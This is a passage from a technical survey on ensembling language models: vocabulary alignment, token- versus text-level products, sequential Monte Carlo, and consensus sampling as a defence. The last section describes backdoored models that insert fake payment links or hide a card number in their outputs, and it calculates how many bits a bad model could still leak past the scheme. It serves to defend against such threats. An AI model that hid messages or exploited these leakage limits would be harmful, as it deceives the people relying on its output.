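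Looser matching can sharply reduce accuracy. MinED, for example, pairs each token with the token in the main model's vocabulary that can be reached with the fewest character changes. When Huang, Feng and colleagues (2024) combined two models this way in *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration*, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.9% for the better model to 18.5%, and the output contained incomplete words.

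### Matching tokens by meaning

A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Two methods use this similarity to translate between vocabularies.

EVA, which Xu, Lu and Zhang (2024) describe in *Bridging the Gap between Different Vocabularies for LLM Ensemble*, uses the tokens that two vocabularies share to learn a linear map between the models' embeddings. The map brings the two embeddings of each shared token close together. EVA then applies it to all the other tokens and measures how similar they are across the models. It transfers each token's probability to at most ten similar tokens in the other vocabulary.

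The map preserves meaning better than form. Between LLaMA and Baichuan, "use" had a similarity of 0.40 with "uses" and 0.32 with "utilize". EVA discards only similarities below 0.1, so it keeps both pairs and moves some of the probability of "use" to words that may not fit the sentence. Even so, combining four chat models of about 7 billion parameters raised accuracy from the best single model's 32.3% to 42.9% on GSM8K, and from 62.8% to 64.3% on TriviaQA.

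Huang and colleagues' method, DeepEn, describes each token by its similarity to a set of anchors, which are the tokens that all the models share. Softmax turns these similarities into a row of numbers R<sub>v</sub> for each token v. A model's next-token distribution then becomes the weighted average of these rows:

$$r = \sum_v p(v)\,R_v$$

DeepEn averages r over the models. To choose a token, it searches for a distribution over the main model's vocabulary that produces this average, starting from the main model's own prediction and taking five small steps.

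The search adds its own error. If the main model has more tokens than there are anchors, many different distributions produce the same r, and five steps may not reach any of them exactly. The result therefore depends on the starting point.

With two models, DeepEn beat the better one by 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points on six benchmarks. On GSM8K, four models reached 56.2% with DeepEn, compared with 53.9% for the best single model. A majority vote over the four models' finished answers reached 63.2%, and combining the vote with DeepEn reached 65.3%.

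### Converting every model to bytes

Computers store text as bytes, each of which has only 256 possible values. An English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character usually takes three. If every model predicts the next byte instead of the next token, all the distributions cover the same outcomes, so there is no need to map between vocabularies. Chan and colleagues also work with bytes when their models have different tokenizers, and proxy-tuning Llama with a pair of OLMo2 models also depended on converting to bytes.

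The difficulty is that a sequence of bytes may stop in the middle of a token. Hayase and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "Hello wor", which OLMo2-1B's tokenizer splits into "Hello" and " wor". The model then gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005, whereas after "Hello" alone it gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03. Adding three correct letters makes the expected word about 60 times less likely because the training text always contained " world" as one token, so the model learned that " wor" is followed by something other than "ld".

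Their program, ByteSampler, therefore considers every way in which the tokenizer could have produced text that starts with the given bytes. It works as follows:

1. It lists all token sequences that cover the prefix and in which only the last token may extend past its end. For "Hello wor", these include "Hello" followed by " world".
2. It removes sequences that the tokenizer would never produce, such as "Hello", " wor", "ld".
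3. It multiplies the model's token probabilities along each remaining sequence.
4. It groups the sequences by the first byte after the prefix, adds up the probabilities in each group, and rescales the totals to sum to one.

To combine models, the program computes each model's next-byte distribution this way, averages the distributions and picks a byte. It then updates each model's list of sequences and repeats. In the first example, both models give "u" 0.60 and "f" 0.40. After "un", model 1 gives "h" a probability of 1 and model 2 gives it 0.9, for an average of 0.95. The probability of "unhappy" is therefore 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, so it is more likely than "fine".

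The number of token sequences could grow exponentially with the length of the text, but almost all of the prefix has only one valid split, so the alternatives differ only near the end. ByteSampler also checks validity quickly, because in the tokenizers it supports, a sequence is valid if every pair of adjacent tokens is valid. These tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by repeatedly merging neighbouring pieces. The rule doesn't hold for Unigram or WordPiece tokenizers.

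The conversion is exact except for any probability the model gives to invalid token sequences. This error seems small. On English text, OLMo2-1B had a loss of 0.85 bits per character when predicting tokens and 0.87 when ByteSampler predicted characters. Predicting characters directly from an ordinary tokenized prefix gave a loss of 6.94.

Repairing a 100-character prompt once took an average of 0.72 extra tokens of computation on top of 23.5, and the model can then continue with ordinary tokens. Combining models, however, requires generating text byte by byte throughout, which slows generation by a factor of roughly the number of bytes in a token. Tokens averaged 4.5 characters in the English test.

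Hayase and colleagues averaged the next-byte distributions of three small pretrained models, Qwen3-1.7B, OLMo2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B. The combination beat the best single model on five of seven tasks. Its largest lead was on WikidataQA, a test of factual recall, where accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.9%. On the other two tasks, SQuAD and TriviaQA, it scored about one percentage point below the best single model.

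Other methods look for larger units that the models have in common. *Token-level Ensembling of Models with Different Vocabularies*, by Wicks, Ravisankar and colleagues (2025), lets each model keep its own tokens but requires the texts they spell to agree, which often improved translation. In *Cool-Fusion*, by Liu, Quan and colleagues (2024), each model generates a short segment of text that ends where all the tokenizers allow a break. Every model then computes the perplexity of every segment, and the segment with the lowest average is added to the output. For example, after "LLMs are", LLaMA-3 generated "not" and Phi-3 generated "trained". The average perplexities were 15.9 and 152.2, so the program added "not".

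Cool-Fusion raised accuracy on GSM8K from 69.1% for the best of three models to about 81%, a relative gain of 17.4%. Most of that gain came from choosing among the three models' finished answers by average perplexity, which reached about 78% on its own. Combining segments alone reached about 75%, and the 81% result used both methods. Cool-Fusion also ran about six times slower than a single model.

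### What goes wrong in long answers

A combined system can create the "Hello wor" problem itself while generating a long answer. In an example from Yun and colleagues, the combination picks "So" as the start of "Sofia". One of the models has "Sofia" as a single token, so its training data rarely or never contained "So" and the rest of the name as separate tokens. It predicts a garbled character instead, which is added to the prefix and leads to more garbled characters.

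On MMLU-redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, combining InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with UniTE helped slightly when the models answered multiple-choice questions directly, but hurt when they wrote out their reasoning first. Without written reasoning, UniTE scored 69.4%, compared with 68.9% for the better model alone. With it, UniTE scored 73.4%, compared with 76.9%. On MATH500, combining Qwen2.5 with EXAONE-3.5 at every token cut accuracy from about 72% to 43.4%.

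Fu and colleagues use UniTE to align different vocabularies and run one randomly chosen model per step. This doesn't remove the risk, because the chosen model may still have to continue from pieces that another model supplied.

Yun and colleagues reduce the damage by combining the models only at selected positions. Their method, SAFE, makes the best model the drafter and works in three steps:

1. The drafter writes five tokens.
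2. The other models check all five in one pass and look for the first position that is both safe and worth combining.
3. The program combines the distributions at that position, replaces the drafted token with the most likely combined token, and lets the drafter continue from there. If no position qualifies, it keeps all five tokens.

A position is safe for combining predictions if the text before it ends at a token boundary for every model. Suppose the drafter splits "Incorrect" into "Inc", "orr" and "ect", while another model treats it as one token. The program may combine their predictions before "Inc" and after "ect", but not in between, so the drafter generates the rest of the word alone.

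Combining is unnecessary if the drafted token would be chosen anyway. The program therefore skips combining at a position if the drafted text matches every other model's top choice, or if its average probability over all the models is above one half. It can check both conditions without translating between vocabularies. In the "unhappy" example, if model 2 drafts "un" and "happy", the program would keep the draft because it matches model 1's top token.

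When the models do disagree, different splits can still spread a word's probability over several tokens. If no token has a combined probability of at least 0.5, SAFE can add the probability of longer tokens to a drafter token that they start with. In the first table, this would move the 0.30 for "unhappy" to "un", which would then beat "fine" by 0.60 to 0.40. Replacing the average with the product rule worked about as well.

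The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on five benchmarks where the models wrote out their reasoning. GaC here is the version that combines the models' predictions only when the main model's top token has a probability below 0.5.

| Models | Better model alone | UniTE, every token | UniTE with SAFE | GaC | GaC with SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | 82.9 | 75.1 | 84.2 | 83.1 | 83.6 |
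| Qwen2.5-7B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 81.4 | 62.9 | 83.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 |
| InternLM3-8B and EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 82.9 | 80.3 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 83.7 |

SAFE combined the models at few positions and ran almost as fast as a single model. With UniTE, it combined them at 4% to 6% of tokens on the two mathematics benchmarks and at 10% to 19% on the other three. With GaC, it combined them at about 1% of tokens on the mathematics benchmarks and at 4% to 8% on the others.

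SAFE beats the better model alone by only 0.2 to 2.2 percentage points, so most of its improvement over UniTE comes from avoiding the damage that combining models can cause. GaC's confidence threshold already avoids much of this damage, probably because a model in the middle of a word usually gives the next token a high probability.

Differences between tokenizers don't explain all the losses. Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B split almost all common words identically, but UniTE still lowered GSM8K accuracy from 85.9% to 80.0%, and SAFE reached only 84.1%. The losses also varied greatly among pairs whose tokenizers differ. On MATH500, combining InternLM3 with EXAONE-3.5 at every token lowered accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.

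Combining models at fewer tokens can also lose some of the benefit. When Yu and colleagues used GaC to combine OpenChat-3.5 and SOLAR-10.7B at every token, the pair averaged 59.7% over five benchmarks, compared with 58.2% for the better model alone. Combining them at only 7.7% of tokens lowered the average to 58.0% but reduced the time per token from 51 to 31 milliseconds.

### Discounting tokens on which the models disagree

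Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Consistency for Robust Test-Time LLM Ensemble*, keep combining at every position but trust some tokens less. One model is the main model, and GaC, UniTE or another method maps the other models' probabilities to its vocabulary. Their method, CoRE, treats a large disagreement about a token as a sign that the mapping is wrong. It averages all the models' probabilities to get a reference p*(v), then multiplies each mapped probability p<sub>i</sub>(v) by

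$$s_i(v) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|p_i(v) - p^*(v)|}{\sigma}\right)$$

with σ = 0.5. The main model's own probabilities need no mapping, so they get no discount.

In one of Zeng and colleagues' examples, two models have written "epineph" and the answer is "epinephrine". InternLM2.5 favours the token "rine". UniTE-style combination has to match this to a token in OpenChat-3.5's vocabulary, and it wrongly chooses " r", which starts with a space. Ordinary averaging then picks " r" and breaks the word. CoRE discounts " r" because OpenChat gives it little probability, so the correct token, "r", is chosen instead.

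A disagreement can also mean that one model has information the other lacks. Suppose the ticket office uses CoRE with the politeness model as the main model. The mathematics model gives the correct refund, "51", a probability of 0.9, which is 0.35 above the two models' average, so the discount factor is exp(−0.7), or about 0.50. With equal weights, the combined score for "51" falls from 0.55 to 0.32 while the score for "50" stays at about 0.16, so the correct answer still scores higher, but by a smaller margin.

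CoRE partly offsets this by giving more weight to confident models. Each model's weight is proportional to the sum of its factors s<sub>i</sub>(v) over the vocabulary, divided by the entropy of its distribution. With a full vocabulary, almost all the factors are close to 1, so their sum is nearly the same for every model and the weights depend mostly on entropy.

The table gives average scores on six benchmarks covering reasoning, factual questions, exams and summaries. Zeng and colleagues combined the best two or three of five models on each benchmark.

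| Mapping | Two models | Two, with CoRE | Three models | Three, with CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinED | 61.6 | 64.6 | 59.1 | 65.5 |
| UniTE | 63.8 | 65.1 | 63.0 | 65.7 |
| GaC | 64.4 | 65.0 | 64.2 | 65.8 |
| EVA | 65.4 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 65.8 |

CoRE helped the crudest mapping most and EVA least, as expected if it mainly corrects mapping errors. Zeng and colleagues tested this more directly by corrupting up to 20% of the mapping. Scores fell by an average of 4.3 points without CoRE and 0.4 with it. But using the best single model on each benchmark would have given an average of 65.3, only about half a point below the best combinations in the table.

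## Why combining tokens differs from combining whole texts

At every token, most systems that combine models rescale the combined probabilities to sum to one. When a system multiplies the models' probabilities, rescaling at every token can give whole texts very different probabilities than multiplying the models' distributions over whole texts and rescaling once.

Suppose two models each begin a text with X or Y, with probability 0.5 for each. After X, model 1 writes "a" 99% of the time and "b" 1% of the time, while model 2 does the reverse. After Y, both always write "c". The last two columns of the table show the results of multiplying the models' probabilities, with a weight of 1 for each model.

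| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Token-level product | Text-level product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xa | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Xb | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Yc | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

The token-level rule starts with X half the time, because both models give X and Y a probability of 0.5 each. After X, "a" and "b" each get 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and rescaling raises both to 0.5. Half of the output therefore consists of texts to which one of the models gives a probability of only 0.005. The text-level product is 0.495 × 0.005 for Xa and for Xb, but 0.5 × 0.5 for Yc, so the text starts with Y 98% of the time, or 83% if each model has a weight of one half.

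The difference comes from the normalising constant Z, the sum of the raw products before rescaling. It is 1 after Y but only 0.0198 after X, which is a sign that the models disagree there. The token-level rule divides by this constant and then discards it. Over a whole text y, the token-level rule gives

$$P_{\text{token}}(y) = \frac{\prod_i P_i(y)^{w_i}}{\prod_t Z(y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}$$

The text-level product has the same numerator but divides it by a single constant. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for one model with its probabilities raised to a power, the two distributions match only if the product of the normalizing constants from each step is the same for every text. The same algebra applies to several models.

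To sample from the text-level product one token at a time, a program would have to multiply each candidate's score by a factor that covers everything that could follow it. For a candidate v after the prefix s, this factor is

$$A(s, v) = \sum_{u} \prod_i P_i(u \mid s, v)^{w_i}$$

where u runs over all possible continuations. With two models and weights of 1, A is the probability that the models, each continuing on its own, would write exactly the same text. It is 0.0198 for X and 1 for Y, which turns the even odds at the first token into 98% for Y. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) gives the corresponding factor for a single model. Real texts have far too many continuations for a program to compute the sum.

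### Averages need weights that change with the prefix

Averaging token distributions also gives different results from averaging distributions over whole texts. Suppose one model uses British spelling 99% of the time and another uses American spelling 99% of the time, regardless of the preceding text. Each sentence they write contains "colour" or "color" and later "grey" or "gray". A text-level average with equal weights mixes British and American spelling in about 2% of sentences, the same rate as each model alone. Token-level averaging chooses each spelling with probability 0.5 at both words, so it mixes them in half of the sentences.

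To match the text-level average, the program would have to update the weights after each token:

$$w_i(s) = \frac{w_i\, P_i(s)}{\sum_j w_j\, P_j(s)}$$

This is Bayes' rule, which raises the British model's weight from 0.5 to 0.99 once "colour" is in the prefix. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) derives the rule for mixtures of reasoning strategies, and *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) uses the same principle to combine forecasters. Conventional averaging, as Fu and colleagues define it, keeps the weights fixed. Real models also adapt to the prefix, so an American model that reads "colour" becomes more likely to write "grey", which narrows the gap between fixed and updated weighting.

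A much easier way to sample from a text-level average is to pick one model at random before the first token and let it write the whole text. But then the models never contribute to the same text, and the expected accuracy can't exceed that of the better model. Token-level averaging can exceed that limit, so a developer who wants two models to help each other has little reason to prefer the text-level average. The text-level version is more attractive when the models' probabilities are multiplied instead of averaged.

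### Physicists who are also authors

Chan and colleagues showed this gap for products using GPT-2 with two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". A product of the two should favour people who are both physicists and authors. The researchers used beam search with the token-level product to find 200 completions that ended in a full stop, then scored each completion in two ways. The token-level score multiplied GPT-2's probabilities under the two prompts and rescaled them at every step. The text-level score multiplied the probabilities of the whole completion under each prompt and rescaled once over the 200 completions.

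Compared with the text-level product, the token-level product gave too much probability to "a great guy." and too little to "Carl Sagan." Words like "a" and "my" are plausible openings under both prompts, so they score well at the first step, even if no completion that starts with them is likely under both.

As a check, Chan and colleagues scored the same completions with a prompt that combines both, "My favorite physicist and author is". The text-level scores had a correlation of 0.958 with this prompt's probabilities, compared with 0.090 for the token-level scores, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

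The test used one small model and one pair of prompts. The correlation may also be high partly because a long or odd completion is unlikely under all three prompts. Measuring the correlation for one of the original prompts alone would show how much this contributes.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) approximates the text-level product without computing the sum over continuations. It writes several texts at once and uses the discarded constants to decide which to keep:

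1. The program starts M empty responses, each with a weight of 1. The partial texts are usually called particles.
2. It adds one token to each partial text, drawn from the token-level product.
3. It multiplies each text's weight by the constant Z from that step.
4. If the weights have become too uneven, it resamples. It draws M texts from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, then makes all the weights equal. Texts with high weights are often copied, and those with low weights tend to disappear.
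5. When all the texts have ended, it draws one in proportion to the final weights.

In the first example, five of ten partial texts might start with X and five with Y. Z is the same for all ten at the first step, so their weights stay equal. The second step multiplies the weights of the X texts by 0.0198 and those of the Y texts by 1. The Y texts then have 98% of the total weight, as they should.

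The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how uneven the weights are. It equals M when all weights are equal, and here it falls from 10 to 5.2. Chan and colleagues resample when it drops below 90% of M, so their program would resample now if the texts continued.

Step 2 may use a different distribution, called the proposal, as long as it can produce every text that the target can. The program then divides the token's raw product by the token's probability under the proposal, and multiplies the weight by the result. Chan and colleagues prove that, of all proposals, the token-level product keeps the weights most even at each step.

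As M grows, the output distribution converges to the text-level product. For any finite M it remains biased, because the partial texts may not include a good opening. With M = 1, the method is the same as the token-level rule, and the example starts with Y 50% of the time. That share rises to 74% with M = 2, 94% with M = 5 and 97% with M = 10, compared with 98% for the exact product.

In SMC, a disagreement between the models also affects the weights only once the texts reach it. If the models disagreed 300 tokens after X instead of immediately, resampling for other reasons might have removed every Y text by then. Ideally, the weight of a partial text would already reflect the expected value of its completions, as *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes, but this is generally too hard to compute. Scoring an unfinished reply with a guide is difficult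 for the same reason.

### How many partial texts are needed?

Chan and colleagues varied M, the number of partial texts, and estimated how close the samples came to the text-level distribution. The estimated closeness improved quickly at first and levelled off at about 10 to 25 partial texts. For the product and minimum rules, expected accuracy usually rose above that of the token-level rule within the first few partial texts and stayed stable beyond ten. For the average and maximum rules, expected accuracy stayed near the mean accuracy of the two prompts however many partial texts were used.

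The table gives the average time in seconds to write one JSON document.

| Model | One prompt alone | Token-level combination | SMC, M = 10 | SMC, M = 25 | SMC, M = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.33 | 1.93 | 4.62 | 8.62 | 19.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.27 | 2.19 | 4.86 | 9.14 | 26.24 |

Keeping ten partial texts (M = 10) takes a little over twice as long as token-level combination. Combining models with different vocabularies takes far longer because the program has to work byte by byte. With ten partial texts, a single document took between 76 and 155 seconds this way.

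The gain in accuracy can be modest. For Phi-4 on word sorting, SMC raised the minimum rule's accuracy from 26.6% to 29.0% and raised the product's by about as much. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases.

Theory suggests that longer texts need more particles. Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, study SMC for a base model steered by a reward. A product of two models fits this setting if the second model's probability for the text serves as the reward. They prove that for a text of H tokens and N particles, the error is at most

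$$\sqrt{\frac{H^2\, C\,(D + 1)}{N}}$$

The error is the largest difference between the probabilities that SMC and the target give to any set of texts. C caps the ratio of a token's probability under the target to its probability under the base model, and D measures how inaccurate the scores for partial texts are. Doubling the text length H quadruples the number of particles that the bound requires. The bound is very conservative. With C = 2 and perfect scores, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1 on a 64-token text would take about 800,000 particles. Golowich and colleagues also prove that, even with perfect scores, the number of particles SMC needs can grow at least in proportion to √H, so some growth with length is unavoidable.

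In the experiments, far fewer particles were useful. Qwen3-0.6B wrote stories under one prompt, and SMC was used to imitate its output under another, with 2 to 128 particles. The error fell as the number of particles grew and was consistently lower than for best-of-n or for weighting without resampling.

However, a closer match to the target didn't always produce more correct answers. On ten mathematics problems, Golowich and colleagues varied how sharply a reward model scored partial solutions. Scores further from the true chance of success often led to higher accuracy. The researchers suspect sharper scores remove wrong partial solutions more effectively.

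### One model multiplied by itself

Combining tokens and combining whole texts can give different results even when every model in the product is the same. If the weights add up to α, the text-level product is proportional to p(y)<sup>α</sup>, called the power distribution. The token-level product is ordinary sampling at temperature 1/α. Because only one model is involved, any difference between the two comes from rescaling the probabilities at each step.

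*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) explains the difference with two-token texts. Suppose the probabilities of "ab", "ba" and "bb" are in the ratio 40:25:25, and the exponent α is 2. The text-level rule squares each text's probability and then adds, so "a" gets 40² = 1,600 and "b" gets 25² + 25² = 1,250. The token-level rule adds first and then squares, so "a" still gets 1,600 but "b" gets 50² = 2,500. The text-level rule therefore gives more weight to an opening that leads to one likely text than to one that leads to several less likely texts, and the token-level rule does the reverse.

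Karan and Du sample from the power distribution with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version according to its probability under the target. It must make these changes one after another, which is slow. *Power-SMC* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses SMC with 64 partial texts. The table gives each method's accuracy on MATH500, in per cent, with α = 4, and its time relative to standard sampling.

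| Model | Standard sampling | Token level (temperature 0.25) | Text level, MCMC | Text level, SMC | Time, MCMC | Time, SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 71.5 | 28.3× | 1.6× |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 | 18.2× | 1.5× |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 16.1× | 3.1× |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.6 | 74.0 | 76.2 | 77.8 | 19.3× | 1.6× |

Lowering the temperature takes almost no extra computation and achieves 60% to 73% of SMC's gain for the first three models, but only about 10% for Qwen3-4B. SMC's running times understate how much computation it uses, because the hardware processes all 64 texts in parallel. A busy server would have less spare capacity to do that.

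In these tests, removing resampling lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 3.6 percentage points. Chan and colleagues found differences of at most 0.8 points when they turned resampling off, probably because their outputs were short. Azizi and colleagues allowed up to 2,048 tokens, over which the weights can drift much further apart.

Two other methods reduce the computation needed. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) estimates the effect of future text instead of running MCMC. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) has a 1-billion-parameter Llama model write the partial texts and weights them towards the power distribution of an 8-billion-parameter model. First-attempt accuracy was 10% higher than with ordinary sampling from the larger model.

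The power distribution doesn't always help. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), MCMC with Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.0% of 90 competition problems, the same as standard sampling and slightly below greedy decoding's 11.1%. On 30 newer problems, it roughly matched greedy decoding. Across both sets, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%.

The power distribution can also harm systems that generate several answers and take a vote. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) tested voting over eight responses with three models on three benchmarks. Switching to the power distribution lowered the score in seven of the nine cases, by up to 18.5 percentage points. Suppose three different solutions, each with probability 0.2, reach the right answer, and one solution with probability 0.3 reaches a wrong one, so the right answer leads by 0.6 to 0.3.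 With α = 4, each correct solution's weight becomes 0.0016 and the wrong one's becomes 0.0081, so the wrong answer leads by 0.0081 to 0.0048. Multiplying different models' distributions with exponents that add up to more than 1 has a similar sharpening effect, so it probably carries the same risk.

### When the token-level shortcut is good enough

The shortcut is accurate when the product of the discarded constants Z is similar for all likely texts. Checking this takes little extra computation because the program already computes Z at every step. A developer can generate a few dozen texts with the token-level rule and add up log Z for each. If the totals for two texts differ by 0.1, their relative probability under the shortcut is off by about 10%. In the X and Y example, the totals differ by 3.9, so the relative probability is off by a factor of about 50. The check can still miss good texts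 that the token-level rule hardly ever produces.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, block token sequences that a tokenizer would never produce, such as "Hello", " wor", "ld". In this case the constants are close to 1. A program can rescale after each token, or once over all valid texts. With six models and two sets of texts, the two methods differed by at most 1.7 bits per text, out of totals between about 160 and 370. Rescaling over all valid texts fitted one set better with every model, and rescaling after each token fitted the other better with five of the six.

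Constraints that exclude more of the model's probability cause larger errors. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes three random binary digits, exactly one of which must be a 1. The valid texts 100, 010 and 001 should each appear a third of the time. Blocking invalid digits step by step produces 100 half the time, because the first digit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though two of the three valid texts start with 0.

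When the answer is a single token, token-level and text-level products are identical. Combining token by token is also a reasonable shortcut for models that rarely disagree, such as a model before and after mild preference training. DeRa's token-level mixtures came close to retrained models in most tests. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) with about ten partial texts is worth trying when the models or prompts differ substantially, share a vocabulary, and produce short answers that have to be right as a whole.

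Whether the text-level product is the better target also depends on the goal. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid found that moving closer to the exact product can lower the reward for helpfulness and harmlessness. The extra computation then produces a more faithful sample from a distribution that serves the user less well.

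## Using agreement between models to limit harm from a bad one

Suppose the ticket office licenses three models from different suppliers, and a criminal has tampered with one so that its refund letters always link to a fake payment page. Nobody knows which model it is. If the office picks a model at random for each letter, which averages their distributions over whole texts, one customer in three gets the fake link. If the office multiplies the distributions instead, any model can make a letter unlikely by giving it a very low probability, so the two untampered models can suppress the link. But if the tampered model gives every letter without the link a low enough probability, its own letter becomes the most likely after rescaling.

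### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that limits the risk even when nobody can recognise a bad output. A model can hide a message in an ordinary-looking text or image so well that no examiner could find it, but that model gives the exact output a much higher probability than the other models do.

The developer chooses s, the number of models out of k that are assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. The program then works as follows:

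1. It picks one of the k models at random, and that model writes a complete output y.
2. Every model computes its own probability for y.
3. The program accepts y with probability

$$a(y) = \frac{\text{mean of the } s \text{ smallest probabilities for } y}{\text{mean of all } k \text{ probabilities for } y}$$

4. If it rejects y, it starts again. After R rejections it abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

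With k = 3 and s = 2, suppose the models give a letter probabilities of 0.010, 0.012 and 0.008. The two smallest have a mean of 0.009 and all three have a mean of 0.010, so the program accepts the letter 90% of the time. If the probabilities are 0.000000001, 0.000000001 and 0.01, it accepts the letter about three times in ten million. A single model can't block a good letter either. If the probabilities are 0.010, 0.012 and 0, the program still accepts the letter 68% of the time.

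A model's risk is its probability of writing something unsafe. Kalai and colleagues prove that the system's risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In one round, the chance of drawing y is the mean of all k models' probabilities for y, and the chance of accepting it is a(y). Multiplying the two cancels the mean of all k and leaves the mean of the s smallest probabilities for y. That can't exceed the mean over any fixed group of s models, including the s safest. Summed over all unsafe outputs, the chance that one round returns an unsafe output is therefore at most the average risk of the s safest models. The factor of R comes from having at most R rounds.

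If the two honest models each write something unsafe once in a million letters and R is 10, the system writes something unsafe at most once in 100,000 letters, whatever the third model does. The proof works for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

### How often the system abstains

The chance that the system answers depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, a system that runs R rounds abstains at most 0.9<sup>R</sup> of the time, which is 35% for R = 10 and 1% for R = 44. More rounds mean fewer abstentions, but the risk bound rises in proportion to R.

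Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, especially in long texts. Suppose two such models differ only in how they choose between pairs of synonyms, with one picking the first synonym 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 80% for a text with one such choice, 53% with ten and 4% with a hundred. At 4%, if a third model writes only things the other two never would, the system abstains 80% of the time with R = 10. The method therefore suits short or tightly specified answers, such as a yes or no or a chemical formula. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest having the large models give short hints to a small trusted model that writes the answer, but they haven't tested this.

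The bound is also of little use if most of the models share a fault. Some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models, and agreement does not protect against those. It protects better against backdoors, hidden triggers planted during training, because an attacker would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models.

Repeated use also weakens the protection, because the bound covers only one prompt at a time. A bad model can leak at most log<sub>2</sub>(R + 1) bits of a secret per response, or 4 bits for R = 15. At that rate, 17 responses could be enough to leak a 20-digit card number, which takes 67 bits to encode.

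In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images as tokens, as all three sources for 30 prompts, and had one source hide a made-up card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with R = 1, 23% with R = 2, 10% with R = 3 and none with R = 4.

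This test was easy because the two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the bad source gave its own image a probability of 1. For this case, the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, and 30 prompts are too few to distinguish these from the observed rates. The experiment confirms that the procedure works as derived, but not that separately developed models overlap enough for it to be useful.

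### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which always returns an output. After R rejections, the program takes the rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, up to s of them. For each output, the program adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the output with the largest sum.

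This adds a term to the risk bound: the chance of reaching the forced choice times the chance that the forced choice is unsafe. The paper argues that this term becomes negligible as R grows, but that takes many rounds when the models overlap little. In the synonym example, the program would still reach the forced choice 80% of the time with R = 10. With R = 1 there is no protection, just as with averaging, because the program returns its only candidate whether or not it accepts it. In the image experiment, the program would return a hidden number in about 4% of runs with R = 4, because the forced choice always selects an image with probability 1 under the bad model if one is among the candidates.

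The paper's experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering probabilities from Qwen models, with 8,000 repetitions. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the answer came from a safe model, came from an unsafe one, or was missing. Each figure for unsafe models is 100% minus the other two.

| Setting | Consensus: safe | Consensus: unsafe | Consensus: abstained | Reliable: safe | Reliable: unsafe |
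|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than half the models unsafe | 20.4 | 7.8 | 71.8 | 82.9 | 17.1 |
| Half unsafe | 15.8 | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.5 | 18.5 |
| Unsafe models collude | 1.5 | 15.6 | 83.0 | 67.9 | 32.1 |

Most of the gain in safe answers comes from runs in which consensus sampling abstained. Answers from unsafe models also became more common in every setting, and about doubled in two. Safe models still gave a larger share of the answers under the new method. In the first row, their share was 83%, compared with 72% under consensus sampling.

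These figures don't test the risk bound, because they record only which model wrote the answer. An unsafe model can write a harmless answer that the safe models would have been just as likely to write. An office that can pass a difficult letter to a member of staff loses little by abstaining, so it has little reason to accept the extra risk.

### Keeping models from reproducing their training texts

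Consensus sampling grew out of work on copyright. A language model can memorise passages from its training data and repeat them word for word. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that never saw the protected work. It calls a model near access-free if, for every prompt and every protected work, the model's output distribution is within b bits of the safe model's. Under the paper's strictest measure, no output is more than 2<sup>b</sup> times as likely as under the safe model. If the safe model produces a given page with probability 2<sup>−300</sup>, a model with b = 10 produces it with probability at most 2<sup>−290</sup>.

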